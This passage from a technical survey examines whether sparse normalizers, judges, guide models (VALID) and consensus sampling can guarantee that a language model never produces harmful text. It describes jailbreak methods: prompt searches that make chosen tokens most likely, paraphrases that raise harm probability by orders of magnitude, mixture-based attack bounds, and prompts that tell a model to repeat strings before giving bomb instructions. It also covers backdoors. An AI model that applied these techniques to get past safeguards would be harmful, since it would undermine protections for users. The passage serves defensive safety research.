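
| Judge | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.9% | 42.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 5.8% | 35.7% |
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 8.3% |
| Granite Guardian | 10.9% | 7.9% |

The judge with the fewest misses would refuse more than two in five harmless requests. For an ordinary mix of users, even a judge that misses 10.9 percent is useful, because a missed request still has to get past the model's own training. But an attacker doesn't choose requests at random. Somebody who finds one wording that the judge misses can keep reusing it, and a low average miss rate offers no protection against them.

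Even a judge that never misclassifies a request can't guarantee harmless output, because under softmax a harmful text can also follow a harmless request. Such a guarantee requires a judge for the answers. The program could run this judge on each partial answer and redraw the last token whenever the judge rejects the result, which has the same effect as masking every token that leads to a rejection. Again, the program would never output a text that the judge rejects, but it would need at least one judgement per token.

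Without a forced refusal, the risk depends on how strongly the model prefers to refuse. Huang and colleagues bound the probability that it departs from the wording of the refusal within the first $K$ tokens. If the logit of the right token leads all others by $\kappa_t$ at step $t$, this probability is at most

$$(|V|-1)\sum_{t=1}^{K}e^{-\kappa_t}$$

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a lead of 20 at each of ten steps, the bound is about 0.26 percent.

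They also propose a more limited form of forcing, in which the program imposes one key token of the refusal and then lets the model continue freely. They state that this brings the extra risk to zero, but that holds only if the rest of the refusal is also forced, as their proof assumes. An answer that begins with "Sorry" can still go on to give the instructions, because softmax gives those continuations a nonzero probability. For the risk to be exactly zero, the program has to impose the whole refusal and then end generation.

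### Learning from examples what to avoid

A judge has to learn the boundary of the harmful set from a limited number of examples. A branch of theory called generation in the limit studies whether any algorithm could do this perfectly, given unlimited time. A "language" in this theory is an infinite set of texts.

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies a game between an adversary and an algorithm. The adversary secretly picks a language $K$ from a possibly infinite list that the algorithm knows. It then reveals the texts of $K$ one by one, in any order, eventually revealing every one. After each text, the algorithm must produce a new one, and it is never told whether its output belongs to $K$. The algorithm succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs are new texts in $K$. The paper proves that one algorithm succeeds for every such list. But Mark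 Gold had proved in 1967 that no algorithm can always identify $K$, because the examples so far may fit both $K$ and a larger language that contains it.

*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) adds a harmful language $H$ from a second list. The adversary now reveals labeled texts from both $K$ and $H$, which may overlap. The algorithm must produce new texts that are in $K$ but not in $H$. If only finitely many such texts exist, or none, it must eventually abstain every time.

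Their first main theorem is that no algorithm can always identify the safe part, the texts in $K$ outside $H$. The proof numbers the texts with the integers and lets $K$ contain all of them. At first the adversary behaves as if only zero and the positive even numbers were harmful. Once the algorithm guesses the safe part correctly, the adversary reveals that −1 is harmful too. After the algorithm adjusts its guess, the adversary reveals that −2 is harmful, and so on. If the algorithm stops adjusting, the adversary leaves $H$ unchanged, and the guess stays wrong. If it keeps adjusting forever, all the negative numbers are harmful, and it has been wrong infinitely often.

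The other theorem concerns generation, which is easier than identification when there is no harmful language. Anastasopoulos and colleagues show that an algorithm for safe generation would also solve Gold's problem. Given two candidate languages, we can ask the algorithm to generate from one while treating the other as harmful. If it abstains, the harmful language contains the other. We can use these comparisons to order the candidates that fit the examples, placing each language before any larger one that contains it. Every candidate that lacks part of the true language eventually conflicts with an example, so the true language ends up first. Since no algorithm can solve Gold's problem in general, none can always generate safely.

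Safe generation can fail even when both languages come from lists on which identification is possible, because no program can decide in general whether one infinite set contains another. A hypothetical device that could decide this isn't enough by itself either, but the problem becomes solvable when the device is combined with such lists.

The task is also solvable if every candidate for $K$ has infinitely many texts outside every candidate for $H$. The algorithm can then use the smallest plausible $K$ and the largest plausible $H$ and always have something left to write. Without that assumption, the same choice can leave it nothing to write, even though safe texts exist. A third solvable case is a finite overlap between $K$ and $H$. The adversary must eventually reveal every text in the overlap, and after that any new text from $K$ is safe. Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that the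 task is achievable for narrow definitions of harm, and that an overly broad definition can itself make it impossible. They mention texts containing the word "bomb" as an easy case, which fits the four-state automaton above.

These theorems are weaker evidence about real systems than they may seem. The task they prove impossible is to avoid harmful text while also answering whenever a safe answer exists. Avoiding harmful text alone is possible, since an algorithm can always abstain. The proofs rely on an adversary who picks the worst languages and the worst order of examples, and they don't estimate how often a system would fail under ordinary conditions. They also require infinitely many texts. A length limit makes the number finite, so a complete list of the harmful ones exists in principle, though nobody could write it down for the 128-token answers discussed earlier. Developers can also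 ask people about any text, whereas the algorithm in the game has to wait for the adversary's examples.

The positive results are also weak because they only guarantee success "in the limit", which means that the algorithm eventually stops making mistakes. This doesn't limit how many harmful texts it produces before then, or provide a way to tell when it has produced the last one.

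## How a prompt changes which tokens are possible

The mask for "bomb" sets the same probabilities to zero after every prompt. Sparsemax, entmax and truncation also set some probabilities to zero, but which ones depends on the logits, which change with the prompt. To use these zeros to support a claim about all prompts, a developer would have to show that they remain zero after every possible prompt.

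### One token, three prompts

In the running example, with logits of 2.0, 1.6, 0.9 and −1.0, the sparsemax threshold τ is 1.3. The third token's logit is 0.4 below τ, so its probability is zero. Suppose a different prompt raises that logit to 1.4 and leaves the others unchanged. Three tokens now pass the sparsemax test, τ becomes (5.0 − 1)/3 = 1.33, and the third token gets a probability of 0.067.

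A prompt can also make the token possible again without changing its logit. If the first token's logit falls from 2.0 to 1.1, the threshold drops to 0.87, below the excluded token's logit of 0.9.

| Token | Original prompt | Third token's logit raised to 1.4 | First token's logit lowered to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.667 | 0.233 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.267 | 0.733 |
| Third | 0 | 0.067 | 0.033 |
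| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the third logit to 1.4 would increase the token's probability from 0.162 to 0.242 under softmax, which few users would notice. Under sparsemax, the token would go from never appearing to appearing about once in 15 draws. Ten thousand harmless samples from the original prompt would not have shown that this could happen.

### The top token always survives

Sparsemax and entmax always give the token with the highest logit a positive probability, because at least one token must have a positive probability and neither method gives a token less probability than one with a lower logit. Top-k, top-p, min-p and p-less sampling also always keep this token. Top-k and top-p select tokens starting with the most likely, and min-p removes only tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the highest.

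η-sampling takes one more step. The entropy $h$ is the average of $-\log p(v)$ over the distribution, and this quantity is smallest for the most likely token. So $h\ge-\log p_{\max}$, which means that $p_{\max}\ge e^{-h}$. The cut-off is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,e^{-h}$, and ε is less than 1, so the top token is always above it.

Locally typical sampling is an exception. It ranks tokens by how close $-\log p(v)$ is to the entropy, and keeps the closest ones until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold. In the running example, the entropy is 1.10, and $-\log p(v)$ is 0.72 for the first token and 1.12 for the second. With a threshold of 0.3, the rule keeps only the second token and drops the most likely one. But this offers little protection, because the rule always keeps a top token with a probability above 0.7, since the other tokens then total less than 0.3.

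An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which of these rules a program uses. If a prompt gives a harmful token a large enough lead, every rule keeps that token in the support, and any lead is enough for every rule except locally typical sampling. The next harmful token must be in the support at every step, but this tends to get easier because the harmful text already written becomes part of the input and makes a fluent continuation more likely. Sparsemax, entmax and all of these truncation rules except locally typical sampling can produce any harmful answer that greedy decoding produces from the same logits.

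### Tokens that can never score highest

Some tokens might be exempt from this because no input can rank them first. A token's logit is the inner product of the token's vector, which is fixed after training, and a context vector that the network computes from the text. Some models also add a fixed bias for each token. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but the vectors often have only a few hundred or a few thousand dimensions, so the model can't produce every possible ranking of tokens.

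Suppose there is no bias and that token $c$ has a vector lying inside the region spanned by the vectors of other tokens, like a point inside a triangle. Then $w_c$ is a weighted average of those vectors, with weights $\lambda_i$ that are positive and sum to one, and for every context vector $x$

$$w_c\cdot x=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(w_i\cdot x)\le\max_i\,(w_i\cdot x)$$

The logit of $c$ is always an average of other logits, so it can never exceed all of them.

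*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) searched 150 published models for tokens that no context vector can rank first. For each token, the program first tries the token's own vector as the context vector. If another token scores higher, the program reflects the context vector across the boundary between the two tokens and tries again, up to 2,500 times. If no attempt ranks the token first, linear programming either finds a context vector that does or proves that none exists with every dimension between −100 and 100.

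Only 13 of the 150 models had any such tokens. All 13 were translation models from a single collection, and none were among the seven general language models tested, which included GPT-2 and BERT. Most of the affected tokens were single characters or garbled text. Only two were recognizable word stems, and both were rare by-products of how the tokenizer splits words. The same study found that with random vectors and 10,000 tokens, such tokens should disappear once the vectors have more than about 30 dimensions. Current models have far more dimensions, so probably few of their tokens are affected, and there is no reason to expect those to be the harmful ones.

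Even a token that can never score highest may enter the support, because it can come second or third and still be above the threshold. The highest-scoring token is always in the support, so never scoring highest is necessary for a token to stay out of the support on every input, but it isn't sufficient. For example, take three tokens at the corners of a triangle, with logits of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.9, and a fourth at the centre. The fourth token's logit is always the average of the other three, here 0, so it can never come first. Sparsemax has a threshold of −0.033 for these logits, so it gives the fourth token a probability of 3.3 percent.

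Under sparsemax at temperature 1, a token always has zero probability if its logit is always at least 1 below the highest logit. Without a bias, this can't hold for every context vector, because a vector close to zero makes all the logits almost equal and gives every token a nonzero probability. Many networks rescale the context vector so that it is never close to zero, and a proof would have to use that fact. The linear programme can't use it directly, because it needs a region with flat sides and the vectors of a fixed length form a curved surface.

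Adding a bias to a token's logit can easily keep its probability at zero after every prompt. If all logits lie between −20 and 20 before the bias, and no other token has a bias, a bias of −41 keeps the token's logit at least 1 below the highest logit. But this is equivalent to a hard mask on that one token, and the model can still produce other spellings and paraphrases of whatever the token stood for.

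### What a typed prompt can reach

The search by Grivas and colleagues covers every context vector in a wide range, but a user can only produce the vectors that some text leads to. A token might therefore score highest for some vector in that range even though no prompt produces such a vector.

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, study a middle case, where the attacker can feed the network arbitrary vectors instead of tokens. They prove that the common type of transformer can then produce any output. Each layer in such a network rescales its input $x$, applies a function $f$, and adds the result to $x$, which gives $f(\mathrm{LN}(x))+x$, where LN is the rescaling. Rescaled inputs have a limited size, so $f$ can't add more than some amount $M$.

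To reach a target $y$, we need an $x$ with $x=y-f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$. The right-hand side has norm at most $M+\lVert y\rVert$, so it maps a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous map of a ball into itself has a fixed point, which is the $x$ we need. The same argument works for every layer in turn. The proof uses almost nothing about $f$ except that it is continuous, so further safety training can't change the conclusion.

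As a demonstration, Jiang and Haghtalab found input vectors that make GPT-2 produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, published years after the model was trained. They state that the theorem does not directly apply to typed prompts, which can use only the fixed vectors of real tokens and have to work while the model writes one token at a time. The result matters for someone who runs the model on their own machine, but it leaves open whether an attacker who can only type prompts could do the same.

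Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, tested typed prompts on Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, chose a target token, and had a program search for up to ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make the target the model's most likely next token.

- When the target was the token that really came next in the article, the search succeeded more than 97 percent of the time.
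- When it was one of the 75 tokens that the model ranked highest, the search succeeded at least 85 percent of the time.
- When the researchers drew the target evenly from the whole ranking, from the most likely token to the least likely, the search succeeded for 46 percent of targets with Falcon-7b.

In the last test, when the search succeeded, tokens that the model had ranked low did not need noticeably longer prompts than those it had ranked high. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after four or fewer tokens were added to the prompt. A token's rank after one prompt is therefore poor evidence of its rank after another, and sparse normalizers and truncation rules select tokens using only rank and score. Each successful search made its target token the most likely, so with the same logits that token would also have nonzero probability under sparsemax, entmax or any of the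 five truncation rules.

The other 54 percent of targets are not proven safe, because the search tried only short prompts and may have missed some that work, and a token can enter the support without being the most likely. However, the experiment used older models and single tokens, and steering a whole answer is harder than steering one word.

Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit on what prompts can do, but only for one attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. If the existing text pushes the layer's output away from a target by more than $k$ times a constant, no prompt of $k$ tokens can correct it. The constant depends on the layer's weights and the existing text. The limit therefore loosens as the prompt gets longer, and *When control meets large language models* (2026) also concludes that longer inputs shrink the set of unreachable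 outputs. Real models stack dozens of such layers with other components in between, and the theorem gives no limit for the whole stack.

### A theorem about mixtures

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* proves, under certain assumptions, that a prompt which brings out bad behaviour must exist, and gives a length for that prompt. Its framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness, and measures a model by the average score of its next sentence.

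The main assumption is that the model's distribution over texts is a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

Three numbers describe the mixture:

- α is the weight of the bad part before anyone has typed a prompt. Safety training makes it small.
- β measures how easy it is to tell the parts apart. If we draw text from the bad part, each new sentence is more likely under the bad part than under the good part, and the logarithm of this ratio is on average more than β.
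- γ is a negative number that limits how well the bad part can behave. Its average score is at most γ, whatever the prompt.

A prompt acts as evidence about which part is writing. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt $s$ the odds in favour of the bad part are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Suppose that α is one in a million, and that each sentence of the prompt is 1,000 times as likely under the bad part, so that β is about 6.9. After two sentences the odds are even, and after three they are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the bad part. The theorem states this in general. For every ε above zero, some prompt brings the average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

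$$\frac1\beta\left(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\varepsilon+\log4\right)$$

In the example, with ε = 0.01, this comes to 2.9 sentences. If better training made the bad part another million times rarer, so that α was $10^{-12}$, the length would rise only to 4.9 sentences, because it depends on the logarithm of α. Making bad behaviour rarer is therefore much more effective at reducing accidents than at stopping an attacker.

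The paper extends the result to some common defences. If the operator draws $n$ answers and returns the best-behaved one, the formula gains a term of $\log n$ inside the brackets, so in the example the attacker needs one more sentence when the operator chooses among 1,000 answers. If the operator starts every conversation with instructions to behave well, the length of the attacker's prompt must grow in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation with several turns, the model's own polite replies count as evidence for the good part, which the attacker has to outweigh. Greedy decoding and top-p don't help, because the prompt moves the entire distribution towards the bad part, and the harmful continuation ends up among the top tokens.

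An experiment with Llama 2 13B chat, a model trained with human feedback to behave well, gives the theorem some support. The bad part of a real model cannot be separated out, so the researchers trained a copy of the model on statements showing the negative side of "agreeableness" as a stand-in, then fed the copy's sentences to the original model. A fit to the data predicted that the original model's behaviour would change after about three sentences, which was close to what happened. A standard instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. The estimate of β was five times higher for the chat model than for the same model before safety training. The paper conjectures that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to pick out with a prompt.

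### Whether exact zeros escape the theorem

The theorem applies only when α is above zero. As α shrinks to zero, $\log(1/\alpha)$ grows without limit, and at zero the formula no longer gives a length. Under Bayes' rule, odds of zero stay at zero however strong the evidence is, so a bad component with no weight in the mixture can never gain any.

This argument doesn't hold for a real network, which computes logits for any text that somebody types, including text it would never write itself. For example, a sparse model without a prompt might begin every text with token A and then write only harmless sentences, giving token B a probability of exactly zero as an opening. Its logits after B might still make harmful text likely. The model can't produce anything harmful without a prompt, so α is zero, but a user who types B gets a harmful answer.

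Bayes' rule does not exclude this, because applying it would mean dividing by the probability of B, which is zero. The model's distribution over unprompted text therefore does not determine what comes after B; only the network's weights do. With softmax, B and harmful text would both have small positive probabilities, and B would be roughly the kind of prompt that the theorem describes. If sparsemax replaces softmax, the theorem no longer applies to the model, but the prompt is no less effective.

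A zero probability near the root of the tree of possible answers blocks the text beyond it only if the model starts generating at the root. A user's prompt can start the model at a node the user chooses, and the zeros on the path to that node then have no effect. Training doesn't reliably prevent this either, because it sets the logits that follow texts in the training data, and an attacker can look for prompts unlike any of those texts.

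### Objections to the mixture

The theorem is less general than its summary, which refers to any behaviour with a nonzero probability. Any distribution can be split into two parts, but the theorem requires a bad part that stays bad after every prompt and keeps the same weight for texts of every length, which softmax alone does not ensure.

A model that ignores its prompt is a counterexample. Suppose it writes each sentence independently, with a 1 percent chance that the sentence is bad. Bad behaviour is always possible, and bad sentences are easy to tell from good ones, but no prompt can raise the 1 percent. The assumption fails because a part that only writes bad sentences would have a weight of at most $0.01^n$ for texts of $n$ sentences, which falls below any fixed positive weight as $n$ grows.

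Useful models do respond to prompts, but they can break the assumption in milder ways. A model may learn to disregard part of what it reads, such as instructions inside a quoted document. It may also change its behaviour halfway through a text and return to refusing after several bad sentences. In the mixture, a bad part stays bad, and the only uncertainty is which part is producing the text. Most of the theorem's strength comes from assuming that each new sentence adds evidence about which part that is. The Llama experiment suggests that this assumption is roughly right for some behaviours in one model from 2023, but it tested opinions and manners, not dangerous instructions. The scores also apply only to the next sentence, though the paper notes that the unit could be a paragraph instead.

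In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) divide a prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker may change the query but not the concept. Without using the mixture or the single sentences, they also conclude that no safety training can fully prevent such attacks. But they assume, among other things, that safety training leaves the harmful answers in the support. To defend this assumption, they cite experiments in which other researchers got harmful answers from safety-trained models just by changing the sampling settings.

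That assumption is fair for models with softmax, but it excludes the case of interest here. If a model's support contained no harmful answer after any prompt, neither theorem would apply to it or prove that it can't exist. Under their assumptions, the theorems show that making harmful answers rare is not enough. Su and colleagues also assume that in the true distribution of text, the query changes how likely each answer is but not which answers are possible. A sparse normalizer doesn't have this property, because rewording the query changes the logits and can change the support.

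### How much a harmless rewording can change

An attacker may not need a carefully built prompt. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 of their harmful requests, without telling it to get around safety training. They then used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each version. Rewording often changed this probability by several orders of magnitude. The table shows two requests in their original wording, along with the most harmful paraphrase for each model.

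| Request | Model | Original wording | Worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | $5.0\times10^{-12}$ | 0.0015 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | $1.4\times10^{-7}$ | 0.0014 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | $9.3\times10^{-7}$ | 0.19 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | $1.3\times10^{-7}$ | 0.28 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | $2.0\times10^{-4}$ | 0.45 |

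The zero for Qwen is an estimate based on finding no harmful answers, not an exact zero. When the question was worded slightly differently, the same model gave a harmful answer about 14 percent of the time.

The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so Angell and colleagues checked the result with plain sampling. For each request in a subset of 100, they drew 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the worst paraphrase. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11 to 61 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5 to 31 percent for Phi-4, and from 17 to 64 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. These figures overstate the harm from a typical paraphrase, but an attacker can try all 25 and use the most harmful one.

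All of these models used softmax, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how often a rewording would bring a token back into a sparse support, but it does give an idea of the size of the changes. Going from $1.3\times10^{-7}$ to 0.28 through a single choice between a refusal and a harmful opening would require the gap between their logits to change by about 15. That is much larger than the gaps of 1 and 2 that guarantee a zero under sparsemax and 1.5-entmax, respectively, at temperature 1. The comparison is rough, because the real change may be spread over several tokens and many wordings, and a model trained with a sparse loss would have logits on a different scale. But to survive changes of this size, a zero would need a much larger logit gap than the training loss requires.

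Testing more wordings helps to predict ordinary use. Angell and colleagues split their 7,725 paraphrases at random, used 30 percent of them to estimate how the risk varies between wordings, and predicted the worst case among the rest. If $F(t)$ is the share of wordings whose probability of harm is at most $t$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new wordings exceeds $t$ is

$$1-F(t)^n$$

The formula's predictions were accurate. If one wording in 100 has a probability of harm above 10 percent, a batch of 100 new wordings has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one such wording. The formula assumes that the new wordings come from the same source as the tested ones, so it can't limit the risk from someone who searches for the worst wording, even if every tested wording had a zero probability of harm.

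## Bounds that hold for every prompt

A prompt can change every logit, so one way to get a guarantee for all prompts is to check the answer against something the prompt can't influence. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) does this with a guide model, a second language model that reads the answer but never the prompt. The method, VALID, is meant to keep a chatbot on its subject, so that a health service's chatbot, for example, can't help with tax fraud however the user words the request. It adapts a method that Nikhil Vyas and colleagues devised in 2023 to stop models from reproducing copyrighted work.

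### How VALID works

The main model is a large general-purpose model that answers the user. The guide is much smaller, and its developers train it from scratch only on texts about the permitted subject. Here $L(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the main model gives answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $G(y)$ is the probability that the guide gives the same answer with no prompt.

1. The main model draws a complete answer $y$ of $N$ tokens.
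2. The program computes $L(y\mid x)$ and $G(y)$.
3. If the ratio $L(y\mid x)/G(y)$ is at most $2^{kN}$, the program returns the answer.
4. Otherwise it discards the answer and draws another. After $T$ failed attempts it abstains. ($T$ is the number of attempts here, not the temperature.)

The operator chooses $k$, which limits how much more probable the answer can be under the main model than under the guide. With $k=1$, the limit is an average factor of 2 per token. The limit for the whole answer grows with its length because small differences between the models multiply from token to token.

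Suppose the main model gives each token of a 50-token medical answer a probability of 0.1, and the guide gives each 0.05. The ratio is 2 per token, which is just within the limit for $k=1$, so the answer passes. If the answer is about tax fraud, the guide might give each token only 0.01. The ratio is then 10 per token, and the program rejects the answer.

An attacker would normally look for a prompt that makes the tax answer more probable, such as "Repeat after me" followed by the text. This makes VALID more likely to reject the answer, because a higher $L(y\mid x)$ also raises the ratio. To get the answer accepted, the attacker has to lower its probability to 0.02 per token. The program then accepts the answer if the main model draws it, but the chance of that is $0.02^{50}$, or about $10^{-85}$.

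### The proof

The general bound follows from the same reasoning. For $y$ to come out on a particular attempt, the program must have rejected all earlier answers, the main model must draw $y$, and $y$ must pass the test. The probability of all this is at most $L(y\mid x)$. If $y$ fails the test, it can't come out at all. If it passes, then $L(y\mid x)\le2^{kN}G(y)$. Adding up the $T$ attempts gives

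$$P_{\text{VALID}}(y\mid x)\le2^{kN}\cdot T\cdot G(y)\quad\text{for every prompt }x$$

Neither the prompt nor the main model appears on the right-hand side, so the bound holds even for jailbreaks nobody has invented yet and for main models with no safety training. But it requires the program to compute both probabilities correctly, with the same settings it uses for sampling.

### Three tests and what they cost

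Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three subjects. They counted texts on other subjects as forbidden, whether or not those texts were harmful.

| Permitted subject | Main model | Weights in the guide | Forbidden texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2B | 33.7 million | Film reviews, an old Bible and other general text |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2B | 109.3 million | News on other subjects, plus the texts above |
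| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | Answers to non-medical questions |

When $k$ was set so that VALID wrongly rejected 10 percent of the permitted texts, 95 percent of the forbidden texts in all three tests had a bound below $10^{-10}$. For the median forbidden text in the medical test, the bound was about $10^{24}$ times lower than the probability the main model assigned to the text after an ordinary prompt.

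The remaining texts matter too, because an attacker can aim for the one with the weakest bound. To bring the bound for every forbidden text in the medical test set below $10^{-5}$, VALID had to reject 15 percent of the permitted answers. Short texts are the hardest to bound because the guide's probability for a text shrinks with every token, so it can still be fairly high for an off-topic answer of a few words.

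A stricter bound also makes the system less useful. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, the main model alone scored 73.4 percent. Emde and colleagues then counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right option and VALID accepted the full reference answer. The score fell to 66.7 percent with a bound of $10^{-5}$ and to 47.7 percent with $10^{-10}$.

Allowing more attempts reduces false rejections and weakens the bound only a little. Five attempts weaken it by at most a factor of five, and in the medical test they roughly halved the false rejections for values of $k$ above 2. The reduction would have been much larger if every question had an independent 15 percent chance of rejection on each attempt, since five attempts would then leave fewer than 0.01 percent of questions unanswered. The rejections probably fall mostly on certain questions, for which the guide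 assigns a low probability to almost any good answer.

Using a model like the guide alone would be simpler, but such models are poor at the task. On a toy character-sorting problem, a small model trained only on the permitted task produced valid results 60 to 67 percent of the time, compared with 91 to 93 percent for the larger general model.

### From one text to the whole harmful set

Each of these bounds applies to a single text. Emde and colleagues give the example of a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year, and they suggest a bound of about $10^{-9}$. The service answers about 315 million requests a year, so that bound is about right for one text. But a thousand forbidden texts, each with a bound of $10^{-9}$, could together appear about 300 times a year.

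The prompt claim and the all-prompts claim concern the whole harmful set $H$. If all the texts have at most $N$ tokens and $k$ is not negative, adding up the bounds gives

$$P_{\text{VALID}}(H\mid x)\le2^{kN}\cdot T\cdot G(H)$$

where $G(H)$ is the total probability that the guide gives to harmful texts. Emde and colleagues note that they can't compute this sum, because the set is far too large and nobody can describe it precisely.

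The sum would rarely be useful even if they could. For 50-token texts with $k=1$, the factor $2^{50}$ is about $10^{15}$. The bound is therefore below 1, and so informative, only if $G(H)$ is below $2^{-50}/T$, which for one attempt is about $9\times10^{-16}$. To limit the total risk to one in a billion, $G(H)$ would have to be below about $9\times10^{-25}$. Sampling from the guide can't establish either figure, because by the $3/n$ rule even the first would take more than three quadrillion harmless samples.

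Realistic settings make this much worse. In the medical test, the value of $k$ that best separated permitted from forbidden texts was 5.35. For a 50-token text, the factor is then about $10^{80}$.

### What exact zeros in the guide add

If $G(H)$ is exactly zero, the size of the factor no longer matters, because any finite number times zero is zero:

$$G(H)=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad P_{\text{VALID}}(H\mid x)=0\ \text{ for every prompt }x$$

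This follows from the theorem, but Emde and colleagues did not test it. They prove a similar statement for a hypothetical perfect guide that gives every forbidden text zero probability, then use a trained model instead because no perfect guide is available. Their trained guides used softmax at temperature 1 without truncation, so every text had a nonzero probability. A guide with sparsemax, entmax or a hard mask could give some texts a probability of exactly zero.

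If the guide gives any token of an answer zero probability, then $G(y)=0$, the ratio is infinite, and the program rejects the answer whatever $k$ is. Unlike the main model, the guide has one tree of possible answers for all users, and it scores each answer from the root of that tree, so a user's prompt can't start it partway down.

An attacker can still influence the guide indirectly, through the main model's answer. Emde and colleagues discuss prompts that tell the main model to repeat a strange string of characters and then explain how to build a bomb. The string becomes part of the guide's input and may change which tokens the guide allows next. A softmax guide gives every such string some probability, but a sparse guide rules out any string containing a token it doesn't allow, which leaves the attacker far fewer strings to try. Some may remain, so a proof has to cover harmful text after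 every opening that the guide allows.

### The price of the zeros

Somebody has to show that the guide assigns zero probability to every harmful text. Training the guide on a narrow subject doesn't ensure this, because medical texts can plausibly include sentences about lethal doses. Emde and colleagues state that their guides may fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. For example, "Take this with alcohol" and "Do not take this with alcohol" could both pass.

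This is still easier than checking the main model, since there is only one tree to check. If the guide allows only a few thousand answers, people can read them all. If its answers follow a pattern that an automaton can recognize, the proof for the mask on "bomb" also applies. For any other guide, a judge has to check the answers, and judges make mistakes.

A blind guide also lacks the context of the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot for which "Once a year" is a normal answer. The guide will also accept that answer when the user asks how often to shower. The problem is more serious for "Yes, that is safe", which is harmless after a question about drinking tap water but dangerous after one about mixing bleach with ammonia. A blind guide can't exclude the dangerous answer without also excluding the harmless one. Emde and colleagues suggest training the main model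 to repeat the subject of the question in its answer, which would give the guide some of the missing context.

Zeros also make the program abstain more often. Suppose that each token the main model draws has an independent 99 percent chance of being in the guide's support. Then about 60 percent of 50-token answers avoid every zero, but only 13 percent of 200-token answers do. With five attempts at a 200-token answer, the program abstains about half the time, even before it applies the limit on the ratio.

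The program could avoid these rejections by masking the main model as it writes, so that it draws only tokens in the guide's support. The same texts would still have zero probability. However, masking loses the bound on texts to which the guide assigns a low but nonzero probability, and the rescaling after each step can make those texts more likely. The guide's support must also include refusals, or the mask will remove them.

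### Consensus sampling

A different approach compares several models that all see the prompt. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least $s$ out of $m$ models are safe, without knowing which ones. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick one of the models at random and let it draw an answer.
2. Compute the probability that each of the $m$ models gives this answer.
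3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest values divided by the average of all $m$.
4. If the program rejects the answer, start again. After $R$ rounds without success, abstain.

An answer therefore has a good chance of acceptance only if enough models could have written it. The table shows four possible answers for three models with $s=2$:

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Chance of acceptance |
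|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar under all three | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 90% |
| Likely only under C | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.3 | 0.2% |
| Impossible under A | 0 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 68% |
| Impossible under A and B | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

In one round, the chance of drawing a particular answer is the average of all $m$ probabilities. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance leaves the average of the $s$ lowest, and over $R$ rounds the total is at most $R$ times that. For each text, the $s$ lowest values are no higher on average than the values from any fixed group of $s$ models. Adding up over the harmful set therefore gives, for any such group $S$,

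$$P(H\mid x)\le R\cdot\frac1s\sum_{i\in S}P_i(H\mid x)$$

The bound is tightest for the $s$ safest models. If two of three models each have a one-in-a-billion risk of harm and the third always gives harmful answers, choosing a model at random produces harmful text a third of the time. Consensus sampling with $R=5$ keeps the risk below five in a billion.

The factor $R$ doesn't grow with the length of the text, so this bound can be useful for the whole harmful set even if every model uses softmax. However, the bound changes with the prompt, because consensus sampling limits the risk to a multiple of the models' own risk after the same prompt. VALID limits the probability of a text to the same number for every prompt.

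If at least $s$ models give a text zero probability, the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities is zero, and the program never accepts the text. These models can differ from text to text. With $s=1$, a single model's zero is enough, but a malicious model could then force the program to abstain every time. Zeros that come from sparse normalizers hold only for the prompt in question. For zeros to hold for every prompt, at least $s$ models need a mask or another rule that does not depend on the prompt.

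### Shared failures and small overlaps

Kalai and colleagues consider their method better suited to backdoors than to jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger planted in a model, and to defeat the method an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than $m-s$ of the models. A jailbreak doesn't require tampering with the models, and some jailbreaks work on many models from different developers. If one prompt makes all the models give harmful answers half the time, the bound is at least one half and offers no useful protection.

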